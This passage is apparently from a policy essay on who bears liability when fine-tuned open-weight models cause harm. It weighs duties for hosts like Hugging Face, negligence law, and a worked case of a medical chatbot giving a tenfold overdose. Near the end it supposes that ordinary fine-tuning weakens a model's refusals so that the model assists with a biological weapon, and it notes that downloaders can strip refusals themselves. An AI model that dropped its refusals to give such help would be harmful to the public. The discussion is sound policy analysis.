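More limited duties avoid most of this problem. Buytaert would make hosts responsible for showing where a model came from and checking that nobody has tampered with its files. A host could also require developers to name the parent model, which is optional on Hugging Face now, and keep the parent's licence and safety warnings visible on every derivative's page. When a lab reported a serious fault, the host could notify the developers of all the derivatives. Some developers would lie about the parent model, but those who named it correctly would get a useful warning.

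Who owns the host also matters. Nvidia said in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, though in December Infosecurity Magazine was still calling it an expected purchase. Nvidia publishes its own models and sells the chips that people use to run everyone else's. If it controlled Hugging Face, it could decide whether to remove a competitor's model, or one that was dangerous but good for chip sales. A regulator that gave the site new powers would need to specify how the site should use them and let developers appeal its decisions. Williams and colleagues leave the regulation of hosts to future research.

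### Leaving it to existing law

A fine-tuner who harms someone through carelessness can already face a negligence claim. Relying on such claims lets courts deal with mistakes that no legislator anticipated, and it lowers compliance costs for developers whose models hurt nobody. Voluntary guidance could help, because a court might use it to decide what a reasonable developer would have done.

Injured people may struggle to win these cases, however, because they know far less than the developer about how the model works and have to prove both carelessness and causation. Williams and colleagues mention that legislators could help by presuming that a developer was responsible unless it showed otherwise. That wouldn't help the victims of a firm with no money, and it couldn't undo deaths from a disaster.

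Alexander is willing to wait for the first serious harms anyway. He expects open models to lead to a lot of hacking, perhaps costing billions of dollars, but thinks governments would act long before the internet collapsed. He also thinks an early ban would fail politically and use up goodwill that people worried about AI need for more urgent problems. His argument is weaker for biological attacks. He notes that such attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning before a very large one. Even if a warning came, the dangerous weights might already be public.

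### Who could have prevented a wrong dose

The ten-person medical firm is a useful test of these proposals. Suppose it downloads an open model from Hugging Face and fine-tunes it partly on scanned drug leaflets. The scanning software sometimes misses a decimal point, so 2.5 mg becomes 25 mg. The original model gave the right dose, but the firm's chatbot tells a clinic's patient to take ten times that amount, and she ends up in hospital.

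Buytaert would ask who controlled the choices that led to this. His answer overlaps with a common idea in law and economics, that responsibility should fall on whoever could have prevented an accident most cheaply. If a pharmacist costs $60 an hour and can check one dose a minute, testing the chatbot on 500 common doses would cost the firm about $500 for each new version. A clinic that had its own pharmacist check 200 answers a day would spend $200 daily, and every other clinic would have to do the same.

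| Party | Could it foresee the error? | Could it prevent it cheaply? | What could it do afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab | Only that some medical fine-tunes would go wrong | It could post a warning, but it never saw the leaflets | Repeat the warning |
| The firm | Yes, by checking its data or the chatbot's answers | Yes, for about $500 | Correct the chatbot and tell every clinic |
| Hugging Face | No | No | Flag the firm's version, if the firm had posted it there |
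| The clinic | It could expect some wrong answers | Only by checking answers every day, or limiting what the chatbot may answer | Stop using it and contact patients |

The firm should answer for most of this harm. It was the only party that both knew about the leaflets and could test the result, and one test would have protected all its customers. If the chatbot runs on the firm's own servers, the firm can also switch it off within minutes. If the firm has given each clinic a copy, it depends on the clinics to install the correction, much as a lab that has published weights depends on the people who downloaded them.

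The clinic has some responsibility too, because it chose to let patients rely on the answers. It could have limited the chatbot to questions about opening hours and side effects, and sent questions about doses to a pharmacist. It is also the only party that knows which patients to call. A clinic that runs an open model itself may find that no supplier has promised to cover the cost of harmful answers, as Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) warns. Cooley, a law firm, recommends human review, documentation and technical checks. The clinic could ask the ten-person firm to promise to cover that cost, but it would be wise to also ask about the firm's insurance.

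Hugging Face should answer for very little, since its staff could not have known about a missing decimal point. The same is true of the lab, unless it had wrongly told developers in its documentation that the model was safe for medical use without further testing.

### When the base model already had the problem

The answer changes if the base model already gave the wrong dose and the firm failed to notice. If 200 firms had built medical products on the model and each had to spend $500 to find the error, they would spend $100,000 in all, while the lab could have found it for $500. That's a reason to expect more testing from the lab, but the lab couldn't check every fact that someone might need in medicine, law or engineering. The firm knew that patients would ask about doses, so it should still have run its own test. Once somebody reports the error, the lab has a clear duty to warn people,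 and Hugging Face could pass the warning to the developers of every declared derivative.

The lab bears much more responsibility when the base model had a dangerous capability. Suppose someone uses the chatbot to get detailed help with making a biological weapon. The base model could already provide this help but would refuse, and the firm's ordinary medical fine-tuning weakened the refusals without anyone noticing. The lab could have foreseen both the dangerous capability and the loss of the refusals, and tested for them before release. It could then have tried to remove the dangerous knowledge or kept the weights private. The firm and the clinic probably don't employ anyone who could run such a test.

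The firm could still have made its chatbot refuse questions unrelated to patients' medicines, which would have cost little and might have stopped this user. But it would not have stopped people who download the base model and remove the refusals themselves. Only the lab could have protected against them, and only before publishing the model.

The firm still added to the danger, because people who couldn't run the model themselves could question it through a clinic's website. The model uses 500 billion weights for each token, which take up 250 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, and running it requires at least four expensive processors.
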